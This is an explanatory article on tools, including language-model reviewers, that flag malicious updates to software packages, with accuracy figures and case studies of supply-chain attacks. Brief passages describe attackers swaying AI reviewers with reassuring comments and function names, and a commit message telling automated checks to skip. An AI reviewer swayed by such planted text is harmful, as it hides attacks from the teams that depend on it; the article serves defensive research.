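# Language-model reviewers that flag suspicious new capabilities in code changes

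## New capabilities in code and why they are hard to judge

A language-model reviewer uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge whether code is malicious, usually with reasons. Researchers have tested such reviewers since 2023, and some companies now run them on every change their programmers make. Much of the difficulty comes from changes that give a program a new capability, such as contacting a server, running a command or reading a password, because honest programmers add these capabilities all the time and attackers often add them with the same lines of code.

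Take an invented update to a small library that helps programmers publish their software. Its author describes it as a check that the last release went through, and it adds two lines:

```
+ const token = process.env.NPM_TOKEN;
+ const reply = await fetch(statusUrl, { headers: { authorization: `Bearer ${token}` } });
```

The first line reads an access token, a string that works like a password, from the settings the operating system passes to a running program. Anyone who holds a token with publishing rights can release new versions of the owner's software. The second line opens a network connection to whatever address `statusUrl` holds and sends the token there. The library could do neither before the update. Programs ordinarily log in this way when the address belongs to the service that issued the token, but the same two lines would steal the token if the address belonged to a stranger.

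Real attacks come close to this. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes a commit (a saved change) from an attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript. The commit altered a script in the publishing process so that the script read the project's token and sent it to an outside address.

### Packages, diffs and capabilities

Programmers usually rely on packages, units of reusable code that other people publish in a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Installing a package also installs the other packages it needs, called its dependencies. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 79 outside packages that a single npm package implicitly trusts. When a package's maintainer releases a new version, many projects install it automatically.

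A diff lists the lines added and removed between two versions of some code; the plus signs above mark added lines. On a shared project, programmers usually submit a diff for review as a pull request, a proposed change to the code repository, before anyone merges it. A reviewer can see a change in the pull request or later, in the diff between two published versions of a package. These two diffs may not match, because someone with publishing rights may be able to upload code that was never in the repository.

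Some packages also carry an install script, a command that runs automatically during installation. On npm, these scripts have traditionally run with all the privileges of the user who typed the install command, before any program uses the package. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare one, according to a figure cited by Guo and colleagues. In *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), GitHub announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless a project had explicitly allowed them. Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that version 12 came out on 8 July 2026.

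A capability is something code can do to its surroundings, and three kinds matter most here. Network access lets a program send data out and fetch new code. Process execution lets it start other programs, including a command shell, through which it can do nearly anything the user could do. Secret access lets it read passwords, tokens and keys in files, settings or the memory of another program. Each is ordinary on its own. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* that signs of malice may be harmless singly and malicious in combination. But the same combination can also be harmless, since stealing a token over the internet and logging in to a service both require secret access and network access.

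### The gap between capability and intent

The call that uses a capability does not reveal the intent, or purpose, behind it. Guo and colleagues name this the capability-intent gap. Their example is `child_process.exec`, a function JavaScript programs use to start another process. The same call can run a build script, which turns source code into a finished program, or a reverse shell, which gives someone at the other end of a network connection control of the machine.

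Whether an update adds a capability is therefore a separate question from whether it is malicious. A library that starts checking for newer versions of itself gains network access without harming anyone. Now suppose the two lines above have been in the library for years and are harmless. An update that changes only the value of `statusUrl` adds no capability, but it could still enable theft.

The first claim is mostly a matter of fact. Two people who carefully compare the old and new versions should agree on it, unless the author has disguised the code. The second depends on information that may not be in the added lines, such as where an address leads, what the package is for, and who made the change. Datadog, the monitoring company where Lamb and colleagues built their reviewer, ran it on the Nx commit, and several of the reasons it returned were about this kind of context rather than capabilities: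 the address had no connection to the project, the author appeared to be an outsider, and the commit message contained an instruction to skip the automated checks.

Existing tools address the two claims to different degrees. Rule-based scanners, which flag code that matches patterns or data flows written down in advance, mostly address the first. Some use taint analysis, which traces data from a sensitive source, such as a password file, to a place where it leaves the program. This narrows the gap considerably, although a rule that flags every token sent over the network would also flag the honest login. Other tools run a package in isolation and record what it does, which shows the capabilities it uses. *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, similarly recommends establishing how software normally behaves,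 watching for unexpected processes and network traffic during installation, and raising an alert when a dependency starts to behave differently. Such an alert shows that a behavior is new, but whoever reads it must still judge whether the behavior is hostile.

Classifiers trained on older malware measure how closely a package resembles past attacks, which is a stand-in for intent. The main attraction of language-model reviewers is that they judge intent directly. Lamb and colleagues complain that traditional static tools "don't understand intent", and that a legitimate change to a system's permissions can look just like abuse. That criticism is fair, but a language model has no direct access to the author's intent either. It infers a purpose from names, comments, addresses and any background the system supplies, much of which an attacker can write. Only tests can show how well this inference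 works.

### Why the question became urgent

Attackers have long published their own npm packages, often under names that resemble popular ones, and waited for someone to install them by mistake. They can reach far more people by taking over a package already in use. Researchers at Databricks, a data and AI company, examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026), hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. The download figures are monthly snapshots from the time of each scan, so they reflect how popular the packages were rather than how many machines were infected.

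Attackers have repeatedly added malware to new versions of existing packages. In September 2025 a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). On 31 March 2026 attackers whom Microsoft linked to North Korea released two versions of axios, a package with over 70 million weekly downloads, with one added dependency whose install script fetched remote-control malware. On 4 August 2026 attackers used a hijacked maintainer account to release a version of the package cacheable that still worked normally but ran a credential stealer during installation. The release was part of a worm attack that poisoned more than 400 packages, according to OSV's *Malicious code in cacheable (npm)* (2026),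 an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malware.

The axios case shows that a new capability may not be visible in the diff. The attackers left the source code of axios alone and changed only its manifest, the file that lists a package's dependencies. Nothing in that change opens a connection or starts a process, but the dependency it added did both. The attackers had first published a clean version of the dependency to give it a history. Microsoft also found no commit in the axios repository matching the malicious release, so a reviewer that read only pull requests would not have seen the change.

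In the cacheable attack, by contrast, the attackers pushed their code to the project's own repository and let its normal build system publish the result. The release therefore carried a valid signed provenance record, which certifies where and how a package was built. The record was accurate, but it doesn't show whether the source code is malicious. The change was visible in the repository. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) traced the first wave to a commit that added an install hook and two files of malware. The packages in that wave had about 515 million weekly downloads in total, but this figure includes a lot of double counting because many projects install several of them together. The attack came four weeks after npm 12 turned install scripts off by default. The scripts presumably still ran because many machines had older versions of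 npm or had allowed them.

Most of the hijackings in the Databricks study used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged. A familiar publisher is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe, and reviewers have to rely more on the update's content.

Reviewers also have much more code to read. Datadog's programmers open nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, and Lamb and colleagues say the number is growing rapidly as AI assistants write more of the code. They worry that reviewers get tired and that machine-written code tends to be wordy. Nearly all of those changes are harmless, which creates a separate problem for any tool that tries to find the harmful ones.

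### Accuracy when attacks are rare

Four measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of malicious items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, which is what matters to the person investigating the alarms. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

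Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one kind of item, so they do not change merely because attacks become rarer. Precision does. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $p$ for the share of all items that are malicious. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of all items that are malicious and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless but flagged.

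Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is malicious, and a reviewer has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 updates, 100 are malicious and the reviewer flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 4,995 false alarms. Precision is 95 out of 5,090, or about 2%, so someone has to check more than 50 alarms for each attack found. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.4% and recall stays the same, false alarms drop to about 400 and precision rises to about 19%. That is roughly five alarms per attack found, which a security team could handle. Raising recall to 100% while the false-positive rate stays at 5% would leave precision at about 2%.

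The same arithmetic makes published scores hard to compare, because researchers use test sets with very different ratios of harmless to malicious packages. Guo and colleagues used 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Ryan and colleagues estimated that PyPI holds about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, but built a collection at 10 to 1 because a realistic ratio would have cost too much to run. The table applies the formula to each of these mixtures for an imaginary reviewer with 95% recall.

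| Mixture of items | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.4% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' test set (nearly even) | 94% | 99.5% |
| 10 harmless to 1 malicious | 66% | 96% |
| 73 harmless to 1 malicious (PyPI estimate) | 21% | 76% |
| 999 harmless to 1 malicious | 2% | 19% |

The reviewer is the same in every row, but F1 falls along with precision. At a false-positive rate of 5%, F1 is about 95% in the first row and below 4% in the last.

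The most realistic row depends on what the reviewer reads. The PyPI estimate compares all malicious packages on record with the whole registry, and counts packages rather than updates. For updates to established packages, even 1 in 1,000 is probably too high in an ordinary month, since the Databricks researchers found only a few hijacked packages a month outside three large waves. Inside a company, the malicious share may be lower still. At Datadog's volume, a false-positive rate of 5% would mean about 500 false alarms a week, and 0.4% would mean about 40.

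Rarity also limits what one can conclude from a telling sign. Databricks researchers found that attackers had added or changed install scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions, against 4% of the packages that attackers had created themselves, EconoTimes reported. The company's own scanner had already caught all of these hijacked versions. A rule that flags every update with a new or changed install script would have had a recall of 78% on them. Its precision also depends on how often harmless updates add or change install scripts, which the 78% doesn't measure.

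## What rule-based scanners detect

Rule-based scanners differ mainly in how much evidence they require before flagging a package. Some flag a package for a single call to a sensitive function, while others require evidence that private data leaves the machine. Guo and colleagues examined the rules of the scanners they tested as well as their scores, so they can explain why each scanner succeeds or fails.

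### Matching calls and text

Packj lists 56 JavaScript functions that let code access files, the network or other programs, and sorts them into 10 permission categories. Its static mode, which analyzes code without running it, flags any package that uses any of these functions.

Flagging packages by the calls they make catches nearly all malware, since malware has to call something to do harm. Attackers can scramble the strings in their code, but the calls usually remain, and Packj still flagged 86% of the malicious packages with scrambled strings. But harmless packages make the same calls, and Packj wrongly flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 in the test set, a false-positive rate of 85.5%. A second mode, which runs the package in isolation and records its behavior, reduced the false alarms to 4,656, still almost two-thirds of the harmless packages.

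At these rates, an alarm shows little more than that a package has a capability. Popular packages are a hard test, though, because they tend to contain a lot of code. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) estimated that 31.9% of packages across the whole npm registry need no access to the network, files or other processes, so a sensitive call in one of them would be unexpected.

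OSSGadget, a Microsoft tool, searches a package's files for 133 text patterns without distinguishing code from other text. The names of two common download commands, `curl` and `wget`, therefore match in a README file or a comment as well as in a program. Guo and colleagues think no update to the rules can fully fix this. Their scores imply that OSSGadget flagged about 79% of the harmless packages. OSSGadget also can't detect whether data passes between two matching lines.

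A list of calls can also understate what a package does. If a program starts a shell to run a `curl` command, the command uses the network, but the only sensitive call in the code is the one that starts the process. Of the malware from 2024 and 2025 in the same benchmark, 12.6% made only one or two sensitive calls, and about half of those packages just ran a single shell command.

### Following data through a program

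Taint analysis checks whether data flows between capabilities. Each rule lists sensitive sources and sinks, the functions through which data can leave. The scanner follows each value from its source through assignments, function calls and format changes, and the rule fires if the value reaches a sink. A package that writes the computer's name to a log file and separately checks for updates would not trigger the rule.

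Datadog's GuardDog combines taint analysis with Semgrep, a tool that matches patterns in code structure rather than raw text. It also checks package metadata and uses an allowlist of known legitimate install scripts to reduce false alarms. GuardDog flagged 90% of the malicious packages and, according to the published scores, about 2.5% of the harmless ones.

In Guo and colleagues' breakdown, two of GuardDog's 22 rules made more than 90% of its detections. One targets abuse of install scripts and the other suspicious web addresses. Neither seems to depend on taint analysis, so taint analysis may deserve less credit than Guo and colleagues give it. The two rules work because npm malware is so uniform, with 72% of the malicious packages attacking through an install script.

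GuardDog does much worse on less common attacks. It flagged only 7% of the packages that generated and ran new code, and 27% of those that tampered with web pages, because its rules weren't designed for them. In 21% of the malicious packages, there was no malicious JavaScript, only a malicious install script. These packages have no data flow to trace, and well-known tools such as husky and prisma use the same kind of script for legitimate purposes.

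*GENIE* requires the most evidence of the four. Gobbi and Kinder (2024) wrote its rules in CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis system, which turns a program into a database that includes a record of how data moves. They monitored npm for removed packages, retrieved their own saved copies, and wrote queries to find other packages that behaved the same way.

One sample collected the computer's name, the user's home directory and the username, combined them into a string and sent it in a web request. The CodeQL query marks the functions that return these details as sources and the function that writes the request as the sink. Another line makes CodeQL keep tracking the data when the program stores it inside a larger object. To avoid false alarms, the full query raises an alert only if all three details reach the request.

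Each query took an analyst 30 to 45 minutes on average. Gobbi and Kinder ran 12 of them over more than 1.8 million packages and found 125 previously unreported malicious packages, with no false alarms. Four of the queries accounted for all 125, and the other eight matched only the samples they were based on.

This precision comes with a large loss of recall. In the benchmark, GENIE flagged 46% of the malicious packages, and its detection rate ranged from 4% to 72% across periods, depending on how well the attacks of the time matched the queries. The query for system details misses packages that steal only one or two of them. GENIE also needs a known sample to start from, cannot analyze shell scripts, and does not follow behavior split across packages. Obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it hard to read, can also prevent GENIE from tracing data through the code. Gobbi and Kinder therefore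 wrote queries that flag obfuscated code as suspicious in itself, although some companies obfuscate their packages to protect paid products.

### Comparing two versions

Packj, OSSGadget, GuardDog and GENIE normally examine one version of a package at a time, so a harmless capability can set off the same alarm at every release. Comparing versions removes these repeats. If $C_{\text{old}}$ is the set of capabilities in the old version and $C_{\text{new}}$ the set in the new one, the scanner reports

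$$C_{\text{new}} \setminus C_{\text{old}}$$

which means everything in the new set that is missing from the old one. The method assumes that the old version was clean. Its results also depend on what goes into the sets, which can be anything from "uses the network" to a particular path that data takes.

*Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages* (Froh, Gobbi and Kinder, 2023) uses 41 CodeQL queries. These cover network requests, new processes, file access, obfuscation, code generated at runtime, and metadata such as added dependencies and install scripts. The metadata queries matter for attacks like the one on axios, where the only change was an extra dependency. Many of the queries match harmless code, so on their own they would raise many false alarms.

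The tool runs every query on the old and new versions and discards the findings they share. It matches findings by file and suspicious code, ignoring line numbers, so code that moves to a different line does not count as new. Each query has a severity score of up to 10. The tool adds up the scores of the queries with new findings, counting each query once, and flags the update if the total reaches 10.

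In version 1.2.0 of the package conventional-changelog, for example, an attacker added code that decoded a hidden script and ran it in a shell to start a cryptocurrency miner. Comparing it with version 1.1.24, which contained none of this, gave five new findings, including the import of the module that starts processes and the flow of the encoded text into a shell command.

The tool flagged the malicious update in all nine packages with a known attack, along with four harmless updates. The test was small, and the team had used some of the nine attacks when designing the queries. On 25 popular packages, the tool flagged 89 of 6,361 versions, or 1.4%. Froh and colleagues presumed these were false alarms. The rate for the web framework vue was 8.1%. React and its companion react-dom lowered the overall rate because they account for 44% of the versions and produced few alarms. Without them, the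 rate is 2.1%.

*RogueOne* (Sofaer, David and colleagues, 2024) instead compares how data moves in the old and new versions of a program, and needs no list of suspicious functions. It sorts the program's objects into trust domains by origin, such as a particular dependency or a part of the operating system's interface. It records a flow from domain A to domain B whenever data from A reaches an object that B controls, and flags the update if the new version has a flow between two domains that the old version lacked.

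In one example, a program reads a secret key from its environment and passes it to a package for secure storage. It also uses another package to publish public data. An attacker adds one line that publishes the key. A list of the program's capabilities would not change, because the program could already read the secret and publish data. RogueOne flags the new flow because the secret had never before gone to the publishing package. In a second example, a program that already saves a server's responses to a file starts saving the server's error messages too. RogueOne raises no alarm because data still moves between the same two domains.

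Sofaer and colleagues tested RogueOne on two collections. One had 333 updates to 12 packages, each with at least one malicious update. The other had one update to each of 341 packages: 150 that other packages depend on most, 150 chosen at random, and 41 with known malicious updates. RogueOne detected over 75% of the malicious updates, with a false-positive rate below 5%. These results are more informative than a perfect score on nine attacks. Some of the missed updates may be ones that RogueOne didn't finish analyzing, because the team counted an update as harmless if RogueOne failed or ran for more than an hour. False alarms arise when a harmless update sends data somewhere new, for example by adding an option to save output to a file.

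RogueOne would probably miss an update that changes only an address, like the new value for `statusUrl` in the invented library. Its default setting puts all the fixed values in a package into one domain, so it should find no new flow. A "Paranoid" setting gives each value its own domain, which should catch a new address written into the code but also produce more false alarms.

### How often harmless updates gain capabilities

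Comparing a package's capabilities before and after an update is useful only if harmless updates rarely add any. Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023) measured this in *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* while testing a tool that identifies what a trusted version of a package can do, then blocks any capabilities added by an update. They examined past releases of the 1,000 npm packages that others depend on most, assuming that every release was harmless. By convention, a major release may break programs that use the package, a minor release adds features, and a patch release only fixes bugs.

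| Type of release | Gains a module or global object | Gains an individual function or property |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| Minor | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| Patch | 14.7% | 20.3% |

The study counted every built-in module and global object of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, as a capability. This covers much more than network access, process execution and secret access. For example, it includes `Buffer`, which handles raw bytes. More than half of the minor releases that gained any capability gained only global objects, so the rate for the more dangerous capabilities is probably lower.

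Attacks often add capabilities. Ohm and colleagues replayed ten past attacks on existing packages, all of which acted when the package ran rather than during installation. The tool blocked nine because the malicious code used modules or functions that the clean version had not. The researchers could not trigger the tenth attack.

A new capability by itself is a poor sign of an attack. Suppose a scanner flags every patch release that gains a module or global object, catches 90% of attacks, and checks 1,000 updates for each malicious one. It would raise about 163 false alarms for every attack it caught. An earlier system by Garrett and colleagues, which looked for unusual changes in network, file and process use, also raised many alarms. It flagged 539 of 2,288 updates (24%), according to *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022), and its developers did not check the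 alarms closely enough to establish whether any were real attacks.

### Capslock and the lower rate for Go

Measurements for the programming language Go are far more encouraging. They come from Capslock, a capability scanner that Google (2023) released for Go packages. Capslock traces chains of calls from a package, including those through its dependencies, to privileged functions in Go's standard library, then reports categories such as `NETWORK`, `FILES` and `EXEC` (starting another program). It can also list the capabilities added between two revisions of a repository. A separate tool from the open-source project git-pkgs can fail an automated build when the code gains a capability that is not on a saved list.

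Capslock lists what code can do, and the reader has to judge the intent behind it. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* gives a sample report in which `EXEC` appears because a library for the version-control program git sometimes has to run git. It also lists the capabilities of the code used in a 2022 attack, which stole environment variables and ran commands from a remote server. `EXEC`, `FILES` and `NETWORK` appear in both reports, but the attack looks suspicious because it packed so many capabilities into one small function.

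McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of version updates to Go packages need a new capability. Part of the gap with npm probably arises because Capslock uses a few broad categories, so a package that already reads files doesn't gain a new capability when it calls another file function. The packages also differ, since the npm study covered only the most depended-upon ones. At a rate of 2%, with the same recall and share of attacks as before, a scanner would raise about 22 false alarms per attack caught. A security team might tolerate that for its most important dependencies. However, the 90% recall comes from the npm attacks and may not hold for Go.

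### Rules written by language models

A language model can write a scanner's rules before any scanning starts. The scanner then runs without the model, and people can inspect each rule before using it. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces RuleLLM, a system that uses malware samples to write rules for Semgrep and for YARA, a tool that searches files for combinations of text and byte patterns.

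RuleLLM first groups similar pieces of malicious code. A language model reads several pieces from a group and drafts a rule for what they have in common, which discourages it from copying details of a single sample. The model then reviews the drafts and merges those that overlap. Finally, the system tries to compile each rule and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix them.

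The RuleLLM study used 1,633 distinct malicious packages from PyPI and 500 popular harmless ones. With GPT-4o, RuleLLM wrote 763 rules that had 85.2% precision and 91.8% recall. Rules written by GPT-4o without RuleLLM's extra steps had 62.9% precision and 56.8% recall. Most of the improvement came from fixing rules that did not compile.

Existing rule collections did much worse, with a recall of 23.4% for YARA and 32.0% for Semgrep. The comparison is not very fair, since most of those rules targeted other threats. Only 46 of the 4,574 YARA rules concerned open-source packages.

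The 85.2% precision is also inflated by the test set, which had more than three malicious packages for every harmless one. The published scores imply that the rules flagged about 260 of the 500 harmless packages, a false-positive rate of roughly 52%. If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, precision would fall to about 0.2%.

Zhang and colleagues do not describe holding back any malware for the main test, so the rules may have had an advantage on the packages they were based on. In a separate experiment, the model wrote YARA rules from two packages in each group, and those rules detected 90% of the remaining packages. This is good evidence that the rules can recognize variants of known malware, but it does not test them on new kinds of attack.

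The rules varied widely in quality. About 40 of the Semgrep rules had a precision near zero, and 127 of the 763 rules matched no malicious package at all, but 278 of the 452 YARA rules had a precision of about 98%. Keeping only the best rules would presumably remove many false alarms, though someone would need to test the selection on packages that weren't used to choose it.

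## The first tests of language models on whole packages

A language model can also read the code itself and judge it without rules. *LLM-assisted Malware Review* (Plate, 2023) described an early trial at Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for open-source software. The company's system watched npm and PyPI for new uploads and searched each one for dozens of warning signs taken from past malware. Plate restored some signs that the company had dropped for causing too many false alarms, hoping that a model could sort through the extra results. One such sign was code that starts a process with `curl` or `bash` in the command. The system sent the suspicious snippets to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked whether they were malicious, yes or no.

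Over several days GPT-3.5 assessed 1,874 uploads and flagged 34. Plate found malware in 13 of these, while 15 were false alarms. Five others contained obfuscated code that did nothing visibly harmful, and one was a demonstration of an attack. Plate was inclined to count these six as correct too, mainly because obfuscated code deserves a closer look, which would make 19 of the 34 flags correct. If only malware counts, precision was 38%. The flags were useful even so, because a person can read 34 uploads, and five of the malicious packages were still available for download when Plate reviewed them. Recall is unknown because Plate only spot-checked the uploads that GPT-3.5 had cleared.

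Most of the false alarms came from incomplete snippets, since some files were too long for the prompt. In two of the misses, GPT-3.5 described the code's capabilities correctly but did not infer malicious intent. One package collected login files for the Steam gaming platform and sent them to an outside address. GPT-3.5 declared the code harmless, but added that its impact depended on the intent behind the address. The other miss was a reverse shell, which GPT-3.5 cleared because none of the steps seemed malicious in isolation. GPT-4 classified that file as malicious.

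Plate also found that reassuring comments, innocent-sounding function names or added strings could turn a verdict from malicious to benign. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore comments did not easily fix this.

*Reviewing Malware with LLMs* (Plate, 2023) reported on a second trial two months later. The system now deleted comments before sending the code to the model, sent more code at once, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 9. It also put the same question to text-bison, a Google model. In 1,098 assessments, GPT-3.5 and text-bison gave the same score 488 times and scores one point apart 514 times. Their scores were far apart on some files, however, and both models can be wrong even when they agree.

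| File | GPT-3.5 | text-bison | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script that sends system details to an outside server during installation | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Harmless mathematics library in compressed form | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Encrypted Python file | 9 | 0 | not given |

text-bison described the compressed library as well structured and documented, although a person could hardly read it in that form. It apparently judged the encrypted file by its name. In Plate's view, GPT-4 gave clearly better ratings and explanations for readable code, but it too gave a high score to a harmless library because the code looked obfuscated.

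That summer, Endor Labs's announcement of a larger report (Harnik, 2023) described language models as unable to classify malware risk accurately in most cases. Help Net Security's *LLMs and AI positioned to dominate the AppSec world* put the success rate at barely 5%. This can't be the share of all verdicts that were right, because GPT-3.5 had cleared 1,840 of the 1,874 uploads in April and most of those were presumably harmless. The models are long out of date, so the trials now matter mainly for the kinds of mistakes they exposed.

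### How SocketAI reads a package

Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*. They used SocketAI, which the security company Socket also runs on new packages in production. SocketAI examines each file in a package separately and gives it a malware score between 0 and 1 over three rounds with the model. A human then reviews anything that scores high.

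In the first round, the prompt assigns the model the role of a JavaScript security analyst, defines malware, and gives examples such as reverse shells and theft of clipboard contents. It also lists things not to flag, such as code that a standard tool has compressed. The model must then identify, in order, the sources from which the code reads data, the sinks where that data could leak or do damage, the flows between them, and anything unusual, before it writes a conclusion. Sources, sinks and flows are terms from taint analysis, but the model traces the data by reading the code rather than by running a formal analysis.

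The model also gives separate scores for malware, security risk, obfuscation and its own confidence. Malware and security risk need separate scores because carelessly written code can be dangerous without being malicious.

SocketAI collects five of these initial reports per file from GPT-3.5, or three from the more expensive GPT-4. The settings encourage varied answers, so that one report may include something another leaves out.

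In the second round, the model receives the file again with the initial reports and must review them critically. It has to check that each reported problem exists in the code, look for faulty reasoning, justify any risk score above 0.5, and challenge vulnerability claims that rest on assumptions. This produces another five or three reports. In the third round, the model picks the best of them and improves it, or writes a new one if all are poor. The prompt instructs it to set the malware score to 1 if it is certain that the code is malicious.

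A package goes to a human reviewer if any of its files has a final malware score above 0.5, the boundary between "possibly" and "likely" malicious on the prompt's scale. The reviewer can read the purpose and conclusion first, then use the sources, sinks and flows to check both against the code.

Zahan and colleagues give the example of a short shell script from the malicious package corporate-delegate-packages. GPT-4's final report lists four sources: commands that return the computer's name, the username, the current folder and the files in that folder. The only sink is `curl`, which sends data over the network. According to the report, the script puts the first three values in the headers of a web request and the list of files in its body. The report also notes that the script encodes the data in base64, which represents any data as ordinary text characters, and that the destination address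 is incomplete. It concludes that the script secretly sends system information to a remote server, and gives it a malware score of 1 with a confidence of 0.9.

Tracing data through a shell script is more than GENIE can do, but the report's inference from data flow to intent is weaker. Base64 is also an ordinary way to put text into a web request, and the report could not identify the server. A diagnostic tool might send the same details to its own developers. The verdict was right, but most of the report's evidence concerns what the code can do rather than its intent.

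### Results on 5,115 packages

The test covered 5,115 npm packages, 2,180 of them malicious. Zahan and colleagues ran SocketAI once with GPT-3.5 (which they call GPT-3) and once with GPT-4. For comparison, they ran 39 of Froh and colleagues' CodeQL queries and counted a package as flagged if any query matched. The percentages below come from the published counts. The last column shows what precision would be with 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, the ratio that Ryan and colleagues estimated for PyPI. This is only an illustration, since npm's ratio may differ.

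| Reviewer | False alarms | Malicious packages missed | Precision | Recall | Precision at 73 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 684 | 60 | 76% | 97% | 5% |
| SocketAI with GPT-3.5 | 195 | 52 | 92% | 98% | 17% |
| SocketAI with GPT-4 | 3 | 90 | 99.9% | 96% | 93% |

The models improved precision. GPT-4 missed 30 more malicious packages than CodeQL, but it raised 681 fewer false alarms. This looks like a moderate gain in the test set, where almost half the packages were malicious. If benign packages outnumbered malicious ones 73 to 1, a person would have to check about 18 CodeQL alarms for each malicious package found, but nearly every GPT-4 alarm would be real.

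The 93% precision is uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's false-positive rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.3%, which would put precision between 81% and 98%. If only 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, the observed false-positive rate would imply a precision of about 48%.

CodeQL was also an odd baseline. Froh and colleagues based the CodeQL queries on collections of known malware, and Zahan and colleagues acknowledge that the test used the same malware, so CodeQL's 97% recall is unsurprising. It would probably miss more attacks of an unfamiliar kind. GPT-4's slightly lower recall is therefore poor evidence that rules catch more malware than models do.

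The comparison overstates CodeQL's false-alarm rate. The SocketAI test used the CodeQL queries alone, and they flagged 23% of the harmless packages. The tool that Froh and colleagues built around the queries, which compares versions and weighs the findings, had flagged only 1.4% of the versions of popular packages. GuardDog would have been a stronger baseline, since it wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the popular packages in Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

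The choice of packages favored the models too. Zahan and colleagues had a budget of $3,000, so they left out very large packages and mostly sampled from the smaller three-quarters of their collection, where packages had at most 25 files or took up at most 175 kilobytes. The versions they tested averaged fewer than four files each. Size matters here because one high score is enough to flag a whole package. Write $q$ for the probability that the model wrongly flags a harmless file. If such mistakes are independent, the probability of a false alarm on a harmless package with $n$ files is

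$$1-(1-q)^n$$

At about four files per package, GPT-4's three false alarms correspond to a per-file false-alarm rate $q$ of about 0.03%. At that rate, a package with 100 files would set off a false alarm nearly 3% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the test. This rough estimate suggests that the low false-alarm rate in the test would not hold for large packages.

Large packages may also make attacks harder to find. SocketAI reads one file at a time, so it cannot follow data from one file to another. Zahan and colleagues found no attacks spread across files in their sample, mostly because they had favored small packages and most of the malicious files were simple.

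The test also contained fewer distinct attacks than the number of packages suggests. GPT-4 flagged 2,092 packages but gave high malware scores to only 1,025 different files, so many packages must have shared a file. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of some attacks. Zahan and colleagues included packages released after the models' training data ended and report that the models could still tell malicious packages from harmless ones. However, they cannot rule out that the training data contained articles about the older packages.

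The labels are another possible source of error. The underlying collection's creators had checked only 900 of its more than 10,000 supposedly harmless packages by hand. If one of the others contained undetected malware, a model that cleared it would be marked correct. The SocketAI team checked 2,530 of the 20,926 files in its sample, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Three of the five authors work at Socket, which sells the tool and helped pay for the study, so an independent replication is especially valuable. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from the published prompts with GPT-4.1 mini, a newer but smaller model, and got similar precision (98.2%) but a recall of only 44.4%. They attribute the low recall partly to the critical second reading. Nobody can now repeat the original GPT-4 test exactly, because OpenAI shut off that version of the model on 26 March 2026, according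 to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

### What the models got wrong

Zahan and colleagues attribute 173 of GPT-3.5's 195 false alarms to hallucination, meaning that the model described things that were not there. Most of these files were empty or nearly so. GPT-3.5 reported that a README containing only the words "place holder" had code that was probably gathering system information and sending it to an outside server. A rule that skips nearly empty files would have prevented many of these mistakes. In the other 22 cases, GPT-3.5 mistook a security weakness for malware. GPT-4 gave the same code a high security-risk score and a low malware score, as the prompt intended.

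GPT-3.5 also gave high malware scores to nearly 1,200 more files than GPT-4 did, and 94% of these were manifests. Some had odd package names or version numbers, and others declared install scripts. The packages still count as correct detections because GPT-3.5 also flagged the file with the malicious code, but a human reviewer would have more than twice as many files to read.

Two of GPT-4's three false alarms concerned dependencies. One project had replaced a dependency with a fork, a separately maintained copy with a different name, and GPT-4 flagged this as a possible attempt to trick npm into installing the wrong package. Zahan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did poorly with developments that came after its training data ended. The other project depended on version 0.0.1-security of a package called http. npm uses that version number for the placeholders that replace removed malware,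 so the dependency was strange but harmless.

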